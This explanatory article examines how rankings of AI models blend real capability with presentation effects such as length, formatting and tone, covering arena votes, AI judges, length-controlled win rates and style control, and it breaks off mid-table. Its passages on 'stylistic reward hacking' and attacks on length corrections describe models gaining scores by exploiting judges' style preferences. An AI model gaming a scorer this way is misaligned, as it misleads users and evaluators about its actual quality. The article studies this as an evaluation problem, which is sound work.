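# Separating real capability gains from presentation effects in comparisons of AI models

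## How AI models are compared and how presentation enters the score

Language models are AI systems that produce text in reply to a request. To rank them, researchers and companies give different models the same requests and score the answers. Sometimes they check whether each answer is right. Often they ask a member of the public, a specialist or another AI model which of two answers is better. These judges can react to length, layout and tone as well as content. A model can therefore rise in a ranking because it gets more things right, because it presents its answers more attractively, or both, so a higher score alone doesn't show that AI has become more capable.

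Capability is what a model can get right or accomplish, however it delivers the result. Presentation is the features of an answer that can change while its claims stay the same: length, formatting (headings, lists, bold type), tone, expressed confidence and framing, meaning the angle from which the answer approaches its subject. Judged quality, the score or preference that a person or an AI model gives an answer, can depend on both. The line between capability and presentation is slightly blurred. Longer answers often contain more claims, so the added length is then not just presentation, and replacing "probably" with "certainly" can make a claim stronger.

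### Votes, AI judges, experts and checking programs

Arena runs the best-known ranking of AI models by public vote. The website began in 2023 as a UC Berkeley research project called Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any request, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them or declares a tie. The site reveals the names only afterwards, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast with the names showing do not count towards the ranking. Websites that work this way are called arenas. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the site asks for a pairwise comparison, a choice between two answers to the same request, rather than a mark for each answer, because a large crowd of strangers will not apply one marking standard but each of them can pick a favourite.

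Arena had about 240,000 votes in January 2024. On November 22, 2026, its text ranking covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in June, in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, that the company's paid evaluation service, which sells performance analyses to AI developers and other firms, had reached $100 million in annualized revenue. The French government runs its own arena, Compar:IA, and clinicians vote in the one that *MedArena* (2026) describes.

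Votes take time to collect, so many tests use an AI judge, a language model that compares or grades other models' answers. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) describes how one popular test, Arena-Hard-Auto, does this. For each of the test's 500 questions, the judge first writes its own answer, then compares the tested model's answer with that of a fixed baseline model on a five-point scale. It judges each pair twice so that neither answer benefits from its position. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins against such a baseline.

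Newer set-ups add precautions. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to compare AI work with a human expert's, with identities hidden and positions balanced. When two other AI judges were added as a consistency check, each pair of judges agreed in 72 to 77% of cases, so the choice of judge alone can change many results. *WorkFactory* (2026) instructs its judge not to guess from style which system wrote a submission, and warns that a submission's claim to be correct proves nothing. Only an experiment can show whether a judge follows such instructions.

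A reward model is similar to an AI judge. It is trained on human preferences to score answers, and developers use it mainly to train other models. Arena notes on its blog that most language models are optimized against an AI judge or a reward model that serves as a proxy for human preference. A scorer that favors a certain style can therefore distort a ranking and also influence how the next model writes.

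Expert graders are expensive. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations, in which people from the relevant occupation ranked work by models and human professionals. The grading was blinded, meaning the work was unlabeled to hide who or what had produced it. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, yet two experts agreed only 71% of the time. Expertise helps graders notice a wrong figure, but they can still like a tidy spreadsheet, and the GDPval experts often weighed structure, style, format and aesthetics along with correctness.

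Checkable tasks can be scored without relying on anyone's impression because a program can verify the result with a known answer, a test or a formal proof checker. Examples include multiple-choice questions, sums and software that must pass a set of tests. But Chiang and colleagues point out that fixed sets of questions can leak into the data developers train their models on, that closed questions are not much like everyday use, and that no one can establish a definitive right answer for many complex requests. Preference-based scoring is still used largely because of this last problem.

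In practice, rankings can combine these methods. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records the June launch of Agent Arena, which ranks models on longer tasks using votes and behaviour such as file downloads, retries and signs of disapproval. In October, Arena began using an AI judge to decide whether a failed command was the model's own fault, one of the ranking's measurements, because its simple rules had kept flagging correct commands as failures.

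The choice of method changes which models rank highest. Feuer and colleagues compared the standings of eight leading models on four tests. LiveBench and HELM, which both use known answers, correlated at 0.94 (1 would be perfect agreement). The two preference tests, Arena-Hard-Auto and Chatbot Arena, correlated at 0.81. Correlations between a known-answer test and a preference test ranged from 0.40 to 0.68. Presentation is one possible reason for these lower correlations, but the two kinds of test also use different questions, and eight models is a small sample.

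### From votes to ratings

A pile of wins and losses is not yet a ranking, since not every model has met every other equally often. Arenas solve this with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor one number, its strength. The probability that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

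The right-hand side is the logistic function. It equals one half when the strengths are equal and approaches 1 as A's advantage in strength grows. A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

Raw strengths are hard to read, so arenas convert them to a scale like that of chess ratings. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) uses the formula rating = 1000 + 400 × s / ln 10 in its analysis of Compar:IA, where s is a model's raw strength. The 1000 is an arbitrary midpoint, and a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten.

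Suppose A wins 64 of 100 votes against B. The odds are 64 to 36, or about 1.78 to 1, which gives A a lead of 400 × log₁₀(1.78), or about 100 points. If B leads C by another 100 points, the rating model puts A 200 points above C and predicts that A will win 76 of 100 votes against C, even if the two have never been compared directly. That prediction depends on the assumption that one number is enough to describe each model's strength. Feuer and colleagues point out that preferences between texts can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and no set of ratings can reproduce that pattern.

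The gaps are much smaller at the top of the table. On November 22, the leading model on Arena scored 1,527 and the runner-up 1,520. With a seven-point lead, a model is expected to win about 51 of 100 comparisons. The top ten models were all within 26 points of each other. Raising a model's odds of winning by 10% would add about 17 points to its score, whether the increase came from better answers or better headings.

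### One question, two answers

In an invented example, someone asks, "A shop raises a price by 20% and later cuts it by 20%. Is the price back where it started?" One model replies, "No. 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so it ends 4% lower."

The other model's answer makes the same points in 120 words. It opens by assuring the reader that the matter is entirely clear, then puts the multiplication under the heading "Calculation" and the outcome under "Result", with "4% lower" in bold. It ends, "So the price is down 4% and has not returned to 100%."

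On an arena, each voter would pick one of the two answers or call a tie. If 64 in 100 chose the long version, a Bradley–Terry rating would put the model that wrote it 100 points ahead on questions of this sort, although neither model got anything right that the other got wrong. An AI judge told to consider only correctness should call a tie, but one told to pick the more helpful answer could reward the headings. A reward model would give each answer a score, and training would then push a model towards whichever style scored higher. An expert would also state a preference, but in a design like GDPval's the expert adds a written justification, which could show a researcher that the layout had decided the preference.

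A checking program would mark both answers correct if it could find them. Finding the final answer in a model's text is called answer extraction, and it can go wrong for trivial reasons. A program that takes the last number in the text would find 4 in the short reply, but it would find 100 in the long one and mark it wrong. A program that looks for bold type would mark the short reply wrong instead.

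If the long answer is wrong but states with the same confidence that the price is back where it began, a working checking program can immediately tell the two answers apart, and so can a voter who does the multiplication. A voter who skips it can judge only by the confident tone and the headings, and the vote record does not show whether each voter did the multiplication.

### Four routes from presentation to score

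The long answer's result can arise in four ways, called here persuasion, usability, correlation and extraction. They have very different consequences for what a score means.

Presentation can also persuade a judge without informing anyone, as when a voter takes a confident opening for expertise. *compar:IA* (2026) warns that voters in the French arena may prefer longer, more confident or more conversational answers even where the quality of the information is similar. AI judges show a similar tendency. *Style over Substance?* (2026) gave language models that review scientific papers the same papers rewritten in different styles. Five of the AI reviewers significantly preferred fluent, confident English to hesitant, non-native English. The reviewer with the strongest preference scored the fluent version higher on about nine papers for every one where it scored that version lower. To the extent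 that the rewriting left the science unchanged, the extra points reward only style.

People may prefer formatted answers because they are easier to take in. That makes a correct answer more useful to the person who asked. A shopper in a hurry, for example, will spot a bold "4% lower" sooner than a result at the end of an equation. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis by Schneider and colleagues, which pooled 103 studies with 12,201 participants and found that headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people remember and apply what they read. Those participants were learning from teaching materials, not choosing between rival answers, so the finding applies only partly to model comparisons, but it is evidence that some formatting helps readers.

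Presentation can correlate with ratings even if voters don't react to it, because stronger models may write differently from weaker ones. If voters reward only correct answers, but the more capable models also use more headings, answers with headings will still win more often. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang give a plausible mechanism in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. A model that writes out its reasoning step by step produces a longer answer and may well produce a better one. Across the 116 models that Zilinskas and colleagues studied, average use of bold type, lists and headings correlated with the raw rating at 0.60. That correlation fits this explanation and persuasion by formatting equally well, because the ratings come from votes that formatting may have influenced.

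When a program extracts answers for grading, an answer's form determines whether the grader detects it at all, regardless of anyone's taste. A capable model can therefore lose points for putting a right answer in the wrong place.

Persuasion, usability and correlation can't be distinguished from vote records alone, because all three appear as better-formatted answers winning more often. A statistical correction for the advantage of length and formatting removes some of each. Experiments that keep the claims fixed and change only the presentation rule out correlation. Separating persuasion from usability also requires measuring whether readers came away better informed.

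### Should good presentation count as progress?

The case for counting presentation is that, as Li and colleagues write of human preference, "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". Arena likewise lists tone, formatting and emotional resonance alongside helpfulness as components of what people prefer. On this view, models exist to serve people, and an answer that contains the dose of a medicine is not much help to someone who cannot find it in a wall of text. The argument is stronger for paid work, where layout is part of the job. In the GDPval comparisons, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on aesthetics and OpenAI's GPT-5 on accuracy, and Claude came out ahead overall. A client might also have preferred Claude's slides.

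Feuer and colleagues, by contrast, describe a problem they call "stylistic reward hacking". In their tests, an AI judge ranked a small model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) above the far larger GPT-4. They attribute this to the small model's wordy, didactic and blandly polite replies to every request. If style earns points, a developer can climb a ranking without improving its model's answers, and users who cannot check the answers are the most likely to be swayed by style.

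Much of this disagreement goes away once the purpose of the score is clear. Someone choosing an assistant for daily use has good reason to want usability included in the score, but someone asking whether models have become better at mathematics or at finding software faults does not. Persuasiveness is useful to neither of them. Whether to include expressed confidence is harder to decide, because a confident tone helps readers when the answer is right and harms them when it is wrong. Its value depends on how closely it tracks correctness, which a vote between two answers does not measure.

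## Adjusting a ranking for length and formatting

Two corrections from 2024 are meant to remove the effect of presentation from scores after judging, so that models can be compared on substance alone. AlpacaEval, an automatic test with an AI judge, reports a length-controlled win rate, and Arena applies style control to its public votes. Both methods estimate how much extra length (and, at Arena, extra formatting) adds to an answer's chance of winning, then calculate how the model would score without that advantage.

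The arithmetic uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of winning. An even contest has log-odds of 0, a 60% chance of winning has 0.405 and a 40% chance has −0.405. On this scale, the effects of separate influences, such as a stronger model and a longer answer, add up. The logistic function, which is already part of the Bradley–Terry model, converts the total back into a probability.

### AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate

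AlpacaEval gives a model 805 fixed requests. An AI judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, and estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate. The judge prefers longer answers, but the test's designers did not correct for this at first because people had shown a similar preference. After AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, they found that models could gain a lot from the judge's preference, probably more than they could have gained with human readers.

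Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore asked what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a regression, a formula that predicts the judge's verdicts from a few measured quantities. For a model m, the baseline b and a request x, it reads:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{L_m - L_b}{\text{sd}}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

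The model term is the general advantage of m over the baseline, and it is the same for every request.

The length term divides the difference between the two answers' lengths, L, by the standard deviation of such differences, a measure of how widely they spread. The tanh function then flattens large values. A difference of one standard deviation becomes 0.76, two become 0.96 and three become 0.995, so going from two to three adds very little. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length is associated with winning for this model.

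The instruction term accounts for some requests being harder for the baseline than others. γ is the difficulty of the request, and ψ is how much a model's results depend on that difficulty. Without this term, a baseline weakness in an area such as programming would add noise to all the other estimates.

Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulties once, from all the models together, and then fit the remaining numbers for each model separately. Adding a new model to the leaderboard therefore doesn't change the older scores.

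The last step is short. They set the length difference to zero, which makes the whole length term vanish, and average what is left over the 805 requests:

$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = 100 \times \text{average over } x \text{ of } \text{logistic}\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)$$

The adjusted win rate is a prediction about answers that no model has written, since nobody shortens an answer or judges it again. Like an ordinary win rate, it is 50% when a model is compared with itself, and swapping the model and the baseline turns 30% into 70%. Dividing a win rate by answer length would usually break both properties.

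To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked six models to be as concise as possible, or to give as much detail as possible, and scored the answers with and without the correction. All figures are percentages measured against GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers, and the adjusted ones are length-controlled win rates.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: adjusted | Ordinary: raw | Ordinary: adjusted | Detailed: raw | Detailed: adjusted |
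|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

Adding one sentence that asked for detail raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against itself from 50% to 64.3%. After the correction, the gain was 1.6 points. Mixtral's adjusted score hardly moved. The correction worked less well for the older GPT-4, whose adjusted score still ranged from 21.6% to 33.8%, a spread of 12 points compared with 14 for the raw score. Overall sensitivity fell from 25% to 10%, which the paper measures as the standard deviation across the three styles relative to the score. Some of the remaining sensitivity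 may be justified, since a model told to be brief can leave out something useful.

The adjustment also changed the order of the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. Several open models tuned on preference data wrote longer answers than the baseline and fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with those models having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

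### Agreement with voters is not correctness

In the paper's best-known result, length control brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the models and equals 1 when the rankings match exactly, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The comparison covered 38 models, and the improvement fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

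This is good evidence that the adjusted score predicts votes better, but much weaker evidence that it measures which model is right. The Arena ranking of early 2024 did not adjust for length, and its operators found a few months later that length affected the votes. Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard" and concede that internet users may favor surface features over qualities that are harder to check, such as factual accuracy. If the judge and the voters both favor confident prose, for example, a score can agree with the votes almost perfectly and still reward confident prose. A correction that completely removed the effect of presentation might even agree with the votes less.

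### Arena's style control

Li and colleagues took up the same idea for Arena in August 2024. They added four terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{logistic}\big(s_A - s_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4\big)$$

The strengths s have the same meaning as before. The z's describe how the two answers in one battle differ in length, headers, bold passages and lists. Each γ is a style coefficient, the weight that voters appear to give to the corresponding difference. The fitting procedure estimates the strengths and coefficients together. The ranking uses only the strengths, so it estimates which model would win if the two answers had the same length and formatting.

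AlpacaEval gives every model its own length coefficient, whereas Arena estimates a single set of style coefficients for all models. Arena therefore assumes that an extra heading has the same effect on votes whichever model wrote the answer.

Arena measures length in tokens, the words and word fragments in which language models process text. It divides the difference by the sum of the two lengths:

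$$\frac{L_A - L_B}{L_A + L_B}$$

A difference of 20 tokens is more noticeable between short answers than between long ones, and dividing it by the pair's combined length reflects this. For answers of 500 and 520 tokens, the result is 20/1020, or about 0.02, and a reader would hardly notice the difference. For answers of 20 and 40 tokens, it is 20/60, or 0.33, and one answer is twice as long as the other. AlpacaEval's formula treats the two pairs alike. So does the one in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes an arena inside the company's own chat application and uses the plain difference in tokens. Dividing by the combined length has a drawback too. Answers of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens also get 0.33, although the longer one takes several more minutes to read.

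To see how the correction changes a rating, suppose that model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, and that A's answers are always 400 tokens long while B's are always 200. Suppose also that the two models format their answers identically and that the length coefficient, estimated from all the votes on the site, is 0.9.

- The log-odds of a 60% win rate are ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, a lead of about 70 rating points.
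- The length difference is 200/600, or about 0.33, so length explains 0.9 × 0.33 = 0.297.
- What remains is 0.405 − 0.297 = 0.108, which corresponds to a win rate of 52.7% and a lead of about 19 points.

The adjustment removes nearly three quarters of A's lead. With a coefficient of 0.45 instead of 0.9, A would have kept about 45 points. The accuracy of the adjusted lead therefore depends heavily on how precisely we can estimate the coefficient from the votes.

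The coefficients that Arena publishes look smaller than the 0.9 in the example because they apply to differences measured in standard deviations. The original edition of the post, *Does style matter?*, gives 0.249 for length and at most 0.031 for any formatting feature. An answer that is one standard deviation longer gains about 43 rating points. When LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the coefficient for either feature can include some of the other's effect. A coefficient alone is therefore weak evidence of what voters would do if only the lists changed.

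An arena with only a few hundred votes also can't estimate the effects of length and formatting precisely, which makes its adjusted ratings uncertain. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, had ten AI agents each train a chat assistant from the same base model, then let visitors vote between the assistants. They applied Arena's formula to 795 votes from one round and 1,096 from the next. The length coefficient was 0.169 in the first round, with a 95% interval from −0.036 to 0.370, and 0.394 in the second. The coefficient for bold text fell from 0.223 to roughly zero.

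### Where style control is the default

According to Huang and colleagues, style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. They also use it for their own main rating. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the adjustment, but it publishes only one version of its web development, image and video rankings.

Arena's search ranking is an exception to the default. In August 2025, Arena returned it to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model after noticing that style had different effects there. Search answers include citations and links, so a style weight learned from ordinary chat may not suit them.

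Outside Arena, Scale AI's ranking controls for length, formatting and loading time. *SciArena* (2025), an arena for questions about the scientific literature, also treats length and formatting as possible distortions. Independent researchers can run the analysis with *arena rank*, which Arena published under its earlier name, LMArena, and which contains the code for the adjusted leaderboards. Zilinskas and colleagues fitted a version of the regression to the French votes.

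In all these rankings, "style" means the features the operator has chosen to count. Arena's four features leave out tone, so the formula treats a boastful answer and a cautious one the same if their length and layout match. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a 2025 extension that added emoji and positive or negative tone. This changed the order again, moving Claude 3.7 up and Grok 3 down. The extension still doesn't account for expressed confidence.

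### Telling length apart from strength

The worked example took the length coefficient as given, but estimating it is the hard part. Suppose the only votes are between A and B, and A's answers are always exactly twice as long. A's 60% win rate could be explained equally well by A being stronger, by voters preferring longer answers, or by any mixture of the two. Ten thousand more votes would make the estimated win rate more precise but would not help separate the two effects.

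Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove a general form of this for AI judges that compare individual texts. Give each text a quality θ and a fixed length x, and let c be the weight of length. A text's total appeal to the judge is then its quality plus c times its length. Now raise every text's quality by δ times its length and lower c by δ. The total stays the same:

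$$(\theta + \delta x) + (c - \delta)\,x = \theta + c\,x$$

Each verdict depends only on the difference between two texts' totals, so the old and new numbers predict the same result for every possible comparison. Comparisons therefore can't be used to tell which numbers are right. In 48 sets of verdicts from real AI judges, changing c left the best achievable fit unchanged to four decimal places, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

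Software will report a coefficient even when the data cannot determine one. Such programs commonly include a mild preference for small numbers, called a prior or regularization, which determines the result when the data do not. In the model that Xu and colleagues study, this preference causes any part of apparent quality that varies with length to be counted as bias. That is an assumption about the texts, but readers can easily mistake the output for a measurement.

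An arena avoids the exact form of this problem because it ranks models rather than single texts. The same model will write a longer answer than its opponent in one battle and a shorter one in the next. If A beats B 66% of the time when A's answer is longer and 54% of the time when it is shorter, the votes contain information about the effect of length. Arena pools this information from all its pairs of models, while AlpacaEval gets it from one model's answers to 805 requests.

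The information runs out as a model's relative length becomes constant. For a model that exceeded the baseline by the same margin on every request, AlpacaEval's safeguards would credit the whole advantage to the model and leave its score uncorrected. Arena would apply the weight it had learned from other models' battles, which may or may not suit this one. (Dividing by the sum of the lengths means that Arena's formula doesn't cancel quite as neatly as the one above, but what separates length from strength is then mostly the exact shape of a curve that someone chose for convenience.)

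Other biases raise the same difficulty to different degrees. Position is easier to handle because shuffling which model appears on the left breaks any link between position and quality. In May 2026 Arena added two terms for battles that begin inside an ordinary chat. One accounts for voters' preference for the left-hand answer, and the other for an advantage of models from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier replies. A preference for one company's models can be much harder to isolate when the judges are AI models. *OSCAR* (2026) proves that if all the models and judges come from two families, it is impossible to tell from the verdicts how much of a family's result is due to its quality and how much to its judges' partiality towards it.

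### When longer answers are better answers

Variation in length makes it possible to estimate a coefficient, but models do not vary their length at random, so the coefficient can't be assumed to measure bias. A model may write four paragraphs on a subject it knows well and two vague sentences on one it doesn't. Its long answers then win because they are better, but the regression attributes those wins to a preference for length. Setting the length difference to zero then removes points that the model had earned.

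Li and colleagues make the same point with their example of step-by-step reasoning, and they describe their method as observational. In 2024 they hoped to follow it with randomized trials in which the researchers would set the length and formatting.

Loading time is a clearer example. Scale AI found that users of its arena tended to prefer the answer that took longer to arrive, and suggested that they might take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. It therefore adjusts for loading time, which lowers the relative position of models that reason at length before answering. The adjustment is right if the longer wait doesn't reflect a better answer. But extended reasoning helped on the harder requests in Scale AI's data, and to that extent the adjustment penalizes models for reasoning that improves their answers. The company warns that factors it has not measured could explain these correlations.

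The same report contains a stronger example in favor of controlling for formatting. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, often returned plain text through the interface that Scale AI used, while competitors returned neatly formatted answers. The two models ranked lower, but both scores rose once the ranking adjusted for formatting. A missing layout instruction doesn't make a model less capable, so the adjustment probably moved the scores in the right direction.

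Xu and colleagues could directly study how closely quality and length have to go together before the correction does harm, because they built answers whose quality they knew. Each answer contained a fixed number of true and false statements, and its quality was the number of true ones minus the number of false ones. Independently of quality, they added authoritative-sounding but empty clauses to some answers. Under these conditions, with five competent but biased AI judges, the correction raised the share of the best answers that the ranking found by 20 to 32 percentage points.

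The correction helped less as the experiments strengthened the correlation between quality and length, and it became harmful at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. Results on existing data follow the same pattern. The correction helped on LLMBar, a test that includes attractive but worse answers designed to fool a judge, and it hurt on SummEval and Nectar, collections of rated summaries and chatbot answers. With a simulated unbiased judge, which needed no correction, it reduced the share of top answers found from 86% to 79%.

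A correlation of 0.22 is not high. Among ordinary answers to ordinary questions, the fuller ones are plausibly better to at least that degree, in which case a length correction could do more harm than good. The figures come from an AI judge's ranking of separate texts, so they don't apply directly to Arena's ranking of models, but they make it unsafe to assume that an adjusted score is always closer to the truth than a raw one.

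Xu and colleagues propose two solutions, both of which require something besides more verdicts. One is to have trusted graders label a small number of answers and to use the correction only if it improves agreement with those labels. With ten or more labeled answers, this check never wrongly approved a correction in 6,000 decisions, although the true error rate could still be as high as 6%. The other is to present the same content at two lengths. This holds quality constant while length changes, so the comparisons provide evidence of how length alone affects the verdicts.

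### How far an adjusted score can still be moved

Once people know about a correction, they can try to exploit it. Dubois and colleagues tested this on their own metric by cutting nearly all of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters. They left intact only answers that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting set had a raw win rate of 3.7% but an adjusted win rate of 25.9%. Because short answers lost and long answers won in this set, the regression attributed the losses to length and estimated how well the model would have done with full-length answers.

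The remedy was to penalize large length coefficients, so that the fit attributes poor results first to a poor model and only then to length. This lowered the truncated answers' score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. A simpler correction averages a model's win rate on requests where its answer was longer with its win rate on those where it was shorter. It did far worse under the same attack, raising the truncated answers' score by 40.8 points.

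Changing the length of a model's answers can shift even its length-controlled score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a study from Meta and New York University, trained a version of the small model Llama 3 8B to respect word limits, then ran AlpacaEval repeatedly with looser or tighter limits. The same model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29%, a difference of roughly 54 points on an arena's rating scale. At the most favorable length, it scored about as well as Mistral Medium, a considerably stronger entry on the leaderboard. Tight limits can squeeze out content, so part of the six-percentage-point range may reflect worse answers. Either way, a developer could raise a model's position by finding the length that scores best.

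In RSI Arena, the training agents received the votes from the first round and had three more days to improve their models. One model's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. With style control on, its rating rose from 207 points below an NVIDIA reference model to 35 points below. A 61-token answer has little room for explanation, so some of this gain was probably a real improvement in content. Across all ten models, however, gains in the style-controlled rating did not correspond to gains on benchmarks.

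*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that requests often leave the desired length unclear, so there is no correct length to adjust towards. "Give me information about Coco Gauff" could call for two sentences or several pages, depending on whether the person is reading on a phone or preparing an article. The paper instead adds a word limit to each request, based on the shortest answer from three strong models, and counts any answer over the limit as a loss.

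Setting a length limit removes the reward for padding, but the score then also depends on how well a model keeps to the limit. In the study, the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 49% of requests. Llama 3 70B exceeded it on 10% and scored 38.5%, ahead of GPT-4o at 35.7%. On ordinary AlpacaEval with length control, GPT-4o had led Llama 3 70B by 57.5% to 34.4%.

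## What records of user votes show

Arenas have collected millions of votes on answers to real requests, far more than any experiment could gather. Because nobody varied the presentation on purpose, the votes can show what winning answers look like but not how the same answer would have done with fewer headings.

### 137,293 French votes

The most detailed analysis covers Compar:IA, the French government's arena. Lead author Zilinskas, who works there, and colleagues studied 137,293 votes on French-language conversations, excluding ties, and ranked 116 models. In about one in nine conversations, the user kept chatting after voting, so the researchers reconstructed the text on screen at the time of the vote and measured only that.

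They counted the headings, list items, bold passages, code blocks and emoji in each answer, and measured its length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. Then they added the differences between the two answers on these features to the Bradley–Terry model, much as Arena's style control does. Each AI model has its own strength term in this calculation, so a feature doesn't get credit merely because strong models use it often.

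Each result is the change in an answer's odds of winning when it has one standard deviation more of a formatting feature than the other answer. In the regression that included all five formatting features, the odds rose by 19.0% for bold text. If the two answers were otherwise evenly matched, the one with more bold text would win 54% of the time.

| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
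|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

The last column uses the 127,092 votes with a complete set of measurements.

The features overlap, as they do in Arena's data. Lists seem to raise the odds by 16.8% when analyzed alone, but this effect almost disappears once the regression includes the other features. The effects of bold text and vocabulary variety were the most robust when Zilinskas and colleagues changed the set of features.

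Vocabulary variety was measured as the average share of different words in a 50-word window moved along each answer. Unlike simpler measures, this one has almost no relationship with length. It is doubtful whether vocabulary variety counts as presentation, because an answer that names particular laws or ingredients uses more different words than one that sticks to generalities, and probably also contains more information. The association remained when capitalized words were left out, a rough way of excluding names (13.3%), but this does not exclude ordinary technical terms.

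The role of length is similarly ambiguous. Among answers shorter than the median, one standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. Voters may want a complete answer and stop caring about length once they have it, or they may simply prefer longer answers, with a preference that weakens as answers get longer.

Differences between models account for much of the raw pattern. When the regression does not control for which model wrote each answer, the figure for bold text rises from 11.0% to 29.1%.

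The association between formatting and votes also varied by task and subject. Code blocks were associated with higher odds of winning on programming requests (+13.1%) and lower odds on writing requests (−6.1%), which suggests that voters reward them where they are useful. Bold text was associated with higher odds in all 14 subject areas, from 15.0% in education to 63.7% in politics and government, but usefulness is a less obvious explanation for that gap. Some of these groups are small, and simple keyword rules sorted the requests into tasks, so the differences are only suggestive.

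### After a follow-up question

About 89% of the French votes came after a single exchange. In those votes, one standard deviation of extra bold text went with 30.1% higher odds of winning, compared with 7.4% in conversations where the user had written at least twice before voting. When Zilinskas and colleagues accounted for length and language, the figures were 15.8% and 3.1%. The figure for vocabulary variety fell only from 16.2% to 13.7%.

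One possible explanation is that layout matters most when a voter has little else to judge by. Someone who has watched a model respond to a correction knows more about it than someone who has glanced at one answer. The figure for emoji doesn't fit this explanation well, because it moved in the opposite direction, from 2.4% to 6.0%. Users also chose whether to continue, so those who did may have had different questions or read more carefully from the start. Adjusting for subject matter left the pattern almost unchanged, but Zilinskas and colleagues caution that other differences between the two groups, including remaining differences in topic, could still explain it.

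Whatever the cause, it matters for the rankings, because single exchanges supply most of the votes.

### Does adjustment bring a ranking closer to capability?

Removing the associations changes the French rankings considerably. When the regression adjusted only for formatting, Mistral Large fell from 3rd to 24th and GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. When it also adjusted for length and language, 36 of the 116 models moved by ten places or more. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, dropped 48 places.

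Rankings on Compar:IA's live leaderboard, which uses its own version of style control, changed even more. On July 27, 2026, turning the control on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. The adjusted order better fits the expectation, drawn from other evaluations, that GPT-5.3 belongs near the top, but that fit alone doesn't show that the adjustment is right.

Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether style control removes something irrelevant to capability. If it does, the adjusted ranking should agree better with benchmarks that don't depend on anyone's preferences. They matched exact model versions on seven such benchmarks and calculated each benchmark's Spearman correlation with each form of the French ranking.

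| Benchmark | Models matched | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many tests combined) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench (mixed questions) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
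| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
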